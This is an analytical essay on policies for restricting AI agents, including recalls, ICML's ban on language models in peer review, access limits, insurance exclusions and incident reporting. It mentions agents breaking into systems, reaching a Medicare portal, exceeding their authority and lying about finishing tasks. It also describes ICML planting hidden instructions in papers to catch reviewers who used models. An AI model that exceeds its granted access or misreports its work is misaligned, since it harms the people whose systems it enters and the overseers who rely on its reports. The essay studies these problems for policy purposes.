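| Insurance exclusions | Firms that lose cover, and victims those firms can't pay | Claims describe an agent's mistake as a person's |

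### A recall of open-ended agents

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes the broadest proposal. In September 2026 he called for a public boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. On 10 October, after news of another incident involving Anthropic's agents, he went further in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026). He compares the agents to cars with defective brakes and wants developers to withdraw the agents until they can fix them.

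A recall rewards concealment less than an employer's ban does. An analyst whose bank bans an agent can open a private account with the same developer, but after a recall the developer has no such account to sell. A government can also check a few large companies more easily than millions of workers. People could still download a model and run an agent themselves, or buy one from a company in a country without a recall. That takes more effort than opening an account, so a smaller share of tasks would probably be hidden than under an employer's ban. But nobody would oversee these agents, so each hidden task would probably be more dangerous.

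A recall would also prevent less of the risky delegation than its breadth suggests. It would remove shopping agents but not the research agents that developers run on their own servers, and it wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own tests.

One weakness in the comparison with brakes is that a carmaker can find the faulty part and show that the new one works, whereas nobody has an accepted test that an agent will stay within its instructions. A temporary recall could therefore last for years, or end when governments lose patience. Supporters of a recall could reasonably argue that the lack of a test is a good reason not to sell agents with a lot of authority, but that argument is much weaker for an agent that orders groceries.

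### A ban that reviewers had agreed to

The best evidence on how people respond to a narrow ban comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review each other's papers. For 2026, ICML wrote two rules. One banned language models from every stage of reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

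*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. In each paper, they hid instructions that normally only a language model would read, telling it to include two particular phrases in the review. This caught 506 reviewers, and the organisers rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted. They admit the method is easy to get round and may catch only the most careless reviewers.

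The test found violations in only about 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews under the ban. But *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the permissive rule, 91.5% had used one.

Comparing the two rules gives a rough estimate of how much use the ban pushed out of sight, which the surveys of office workers couldn't provide. If reviewers under the ban would otherwise have used language models as often as those under the permissive rule, about a quarter of that use continued in secret (22.5 ÷ 91.5). But the groups differed, because the organisers put nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule under the ban.

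A smaller experiment avoids that problem. The organisers took reviewers who would accept either rule and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It found signs of AI in 51.8% of reviews under the ban and 64.6% under the permissive rule, so by this measure about four fifths of the AI use continued despite the ban.

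Neither figure is reliable. The survey depended on honest answers and excluded the people the organisers had caught. Pangram can mistake human writing for AI, which would make the displaced share look too high, and it can't detect a reviewer who used a model only to understand the paper. But the gap between the figures matters a great deal. If the displaced share is a quarter, a ban lowers risk as long as hidden use is less than four times as dangerous as open use, but if the share is four fifths, that limit falls to 1.25 times.

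Conditions at ICML also favoured compliance. Reviewers had accepted the ban in advance, risked losing their own papers, and could still do the work by hand. Of those who used no language model, 61.7% gave the policy as a reason. Reviewers who broke the rule often blamed their workload, which suggests that a bank that has dismissed half its loan officers would see more evasion. Also, most of the reviewers were using a chatbot for help with a task rather than handing the whole task to an agent.

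### Limits that software can enforce

Task-specific restrictions can target the delegation that matters most. A firm can let an agent check invoices but require staff to make the payments. Staff lose less than they would under a ban, so they have less reason to hide their use of agents.

At ICML, though, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive rule reported at least one forbidden use. The most common were asking for feedback or questions (24.2%), drafting parts of the review (16.2%) and asking about the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% had a model check technical correctness, which the rule didn't mention. A reviewer who asks a model to explain a proof can easily go on to ask whether the proof is right, and several reviewers said they hadn't known which uses were allowed.

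A firm can limit what an agent has access to instead of relying on everyone to know what is allowed. An agent without payment credentials can't make a payment, whatever a clerk tells it to do, and American banks were limiting credentials in this way after July. Limits on access are therefore the most promising restriction for work that depends on company accounts. For drafting and analysis, they do little more than ICML's rule did, because a clerk can paste the file into a private chatbot.

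### Whether anyone reads before signing

Keeping records of agent use doesn't stop delegation, but it makes delegation easier to correct. If the recording process is slow, it can also encourage staff to hide their use of agents. If a declared agent must wait two days for a signature and an undeclared one answers in a minute, staff under pressure will be tempted to use the undeclared one.

There is little evidence that human sign-off catches mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 83.7% of the reviewers who used a language model said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. Nobody verified this, and one respondent admitted that the model may sometimes have changed their final judgement. A firm could run its own test by adding known errors to the drafts and counting how many the approvers catch. Catching nine in ten would show that sign-off is a real control, while catching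 one in ten would show that the firm has delegated the decision even though a person still signs it.

Insurance may encourage firms to keep that signature even if it achieves nothing. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI tool that puts a false note in a patient's file. Professional liability insurance should cover a physician who reads the note and misses the error, because that is ordinary malpractice. Coverage is less certain if the note leads to a prescription without anyone reading it.

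### Whether approved tools replace private ones

An employer can also offer a good tool and log its use. Many employers could do more of this. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which 70% of employees who used AI at work relied on free public tools and 42% on tools their employer provided. In the same survey, 44% of employees admitted using AI against their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their AI use.

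Figures from the security company Netskope seem encouraging. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports that, over a year, the share of users in European organisations on personal AI accounts fell from 79% to 43%, while the share on accounts their organisation manages rose from 28% to 72%.

But the share of people who actively used AI rose from 35% to 65% over the same period. The report doesn't make clear whether the 79% and 43% are shares of those active users. If they are, about 28 in every 100 people had a personal account both at the start (0.79 × 35) and at the end (0.43 × 65). The approved tools would then have attracted new users without reducing the number of people with personal accounts. They may still have helped, since some of the new users might otherwise have opened personal accounts.

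Blocking hasn't removed private use either. BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*, using Netskope's worldwide data, reports that nine in ten organisations block at least one AI application, yet 47% of users have personal accounts. The average organisation recorded 223 violations of its data rules a month, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The number of users had tripled, so violations per user may have fallen.

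Netskope sells tools for controlling AI, and none of its figures show what caused the changes. Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the approved internal ones, so a poor approved tool may change little. To find out whether a good one reduces private use, a company could give it to some offices at random and compare them with the rest.

Of these measures, approved tools give people the least reason to hide their use of automation, but they don't slow delegation and probably increase it. That tradeoff makes sense for someone who mainly fears loss of control, but it does nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment.

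### What insurers refuse to cover

An exclusion is a clause listing losses an insurer won't pay for. A firm that must pay for an agent's mistakes itself has a reason to keep agents away from expensive decisions.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which pay for harm such as injury, damaged property or libel. In July many insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, but an executive who had helped write them didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). By October AIG and Chubb had the option of excluding generative AI, and the Insurance Services Office was considering another exclusion for agents, according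 to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Some insurers have gone further, such as Berkley, whose "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals removes any claim arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity". Cyber insurers, by contrast, are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). This is difficult because an agent can cause a loss using access its owner gave it, with no attacker involved. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

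Exclusions probably deter little delegation so far. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are "silent", meaning policies neither include nor exclude them. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says many firms have also lost cover without knowing it. Her company sells risk evidence to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but if she is right, those firms can't have changed their behaviour in response. Berkley's wording may weaken the incentive to give up agents, because a firm that gives them up could still lose cover when a supplier's agent causes the loss.

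Insurance exclusions for losses caused by AI agents also reward firms that hide their use of agents. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, a firm that logged the agent's part in it gives the insurer grounds to refuse the claim, while a firm without a log can blame the error on a clerk.

Insurance that requires records encourages firms to keep automation visible. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that cover and premiums will depend increasingly on permission controls, human approval and audit trails. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell plans to start selling small and medium-sized American businesses a policy in January 2027 for agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval. To claim, a firm would need to know what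 its agent was authorised to do. Such policies could also lead firms to take more risks with agents, since the firms would no longer bear the whole loss. The policies are too new for anyone to know which effect is larger.

The largest developers already bear most of their own risk. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while specialist insurers estimate the biggest companies' potential liabilities at tens of billions of dollars or more. These companies sell agents anyway, so losing insurance is unlikely to stop them.

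### Making it pay to admit an incident

All these restrictions depend on people learning what went wrong, and developers often learn first. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

OpenAI didn't know about the incident for at least a month, and only better monitoring could have shortened that delay. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. If California's 15-day limit for reporting incidents had applied, OpenAI would have met it only by finding out on or after 26 August. It would have missed New York's 72-hour limit whatever the date. A deadline that starts when a company finds out also gives the company a reason not to look, so a reporting duty needs to come with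 a duty to monitor.

Punishment is hard to set because it can give developers a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a developer loses $10 million in fines and business if it admits an incident. If it stays silent and an outsider finds out, it loses $50 million, but outsiders find only one hidden incident in ten. Silence then costs $5 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet.

Cutting the cost of admission to $1 million would make admitting an incident cheaper than hiding it. But if preventing one incident took $2 million of precautions, the developer would save money by skipping them and admitting the incident. Any cost of admission between $2 million and $5 million encourages both precaution and honesty. If outsiders found only one hidden incident in fifty, hiding an incident would cost $1 million on average, and no penalty for admission could encourage both. The government would then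 have to punish concealment more severely or make discovery more likely, for instance by placing evaluators inside the company.

American aviation shields people who admit mistakes from some penalties, under strict conditions. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator first ran the scheme itself, but NASA took over in 1976 because people hesitated to confess to the agency that could punish them. The regulator waives a fine or licence suspension if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has no recent violations. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and the regulator can still record a violation it discovers another way.

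Airlines have a separate arrangement, which is closer to what an AI developer would need. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an accidental violation before the regulator learns of it, stops it at once and carries out an agreed repair. The airline still pays for the repair.

The ICML survey supports the idea that people admit more when it is safe to do so. More than one in five reviewers under the ban admitted a violation when they could answer anonymously, while detection caught fewer than one in 20.

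But copying aviation would be difficult. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so a report without a name protects the person who wrote it. But only a few companies build the most capable agents, so a report of hundreds of agents attacking a software platform would identify the developer at once. Victims also need to know quickly so that they can change passwords and check their records. Confidentiality would therefore suit engineers who report near misses better than companies whose agents have already broken into someone's system. Voluntary reports about AI, like those in aviation, also couldn't show how often something happens.

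Insurance could undermine such a scheme. The investor David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny cover to a company's directors because of a safety problem reported inside the company. He presents this as a way to make companies take a voluntary agreement on AI controls seriously, but it would also give managers a reason to want safety problems left unrecorded.

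Marcus thinks disclosure is far too weak, and compares the government's request for more disclosure to asking criminals for monthly reports on their crimes. He is right that a company's own reports are not enough. But a recall also depends on someone finding out which agents are defective, and developers will know more about that than anyone else for some time.

### Signs to watch

A rise in reported incidents is as ambiguous as a fall in declared use, because it could mean that agents are causing more trouble or that people are reporting it more honestly. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), Marcus cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other developers, most of them not known to have caused harm. Researchers at the Center for Long-Term Resilience collected nearly 700 incidents from users' posts between October 2025 and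 March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’*. Their count includes agents that lied about finishing a task, so it isn't comparable with the one Axios reported.

It would be more useful to take one kind of serious incident, such as entry into another company's systems, and check who revealed each case first. Google disclosed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper had asked about them, so that case would count as a discovery by outsiders.

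The amount of work people finish is harder to disguise. Suppose each loan officer handled 10 files a day before using agents and 20 with them. If the bank bans agents and each officer still handles 19, the officers are probably still using them. The number of officers alone wouldn't show this.

| Sign | Movement that favours the brake argument | Movement that favours the displacement argument |
|---|---|---|
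| Declared use of agents | It falls while unapproved use stays level or falls | It falls while unapproved use rises |
| Unapproved use, from network records as well as surveys | It hardly changes after a restriction | It rises soon after a restriction, mainly among the staff affected |
| Authority granted to agents | Agents complete fewer tasks alone, and approvers catch planted errors | Formal authority falls, but approvers sign within seconds and miss planted errors |
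| Serious incidents, by who reveals them first | The total falls, and firms reveal most of them | Outsiders reveal a growing share |
| Human staffing of critical functions | Firms hire and train people, and each file takes longer | Staffing and the time per file stay as they were with agents |
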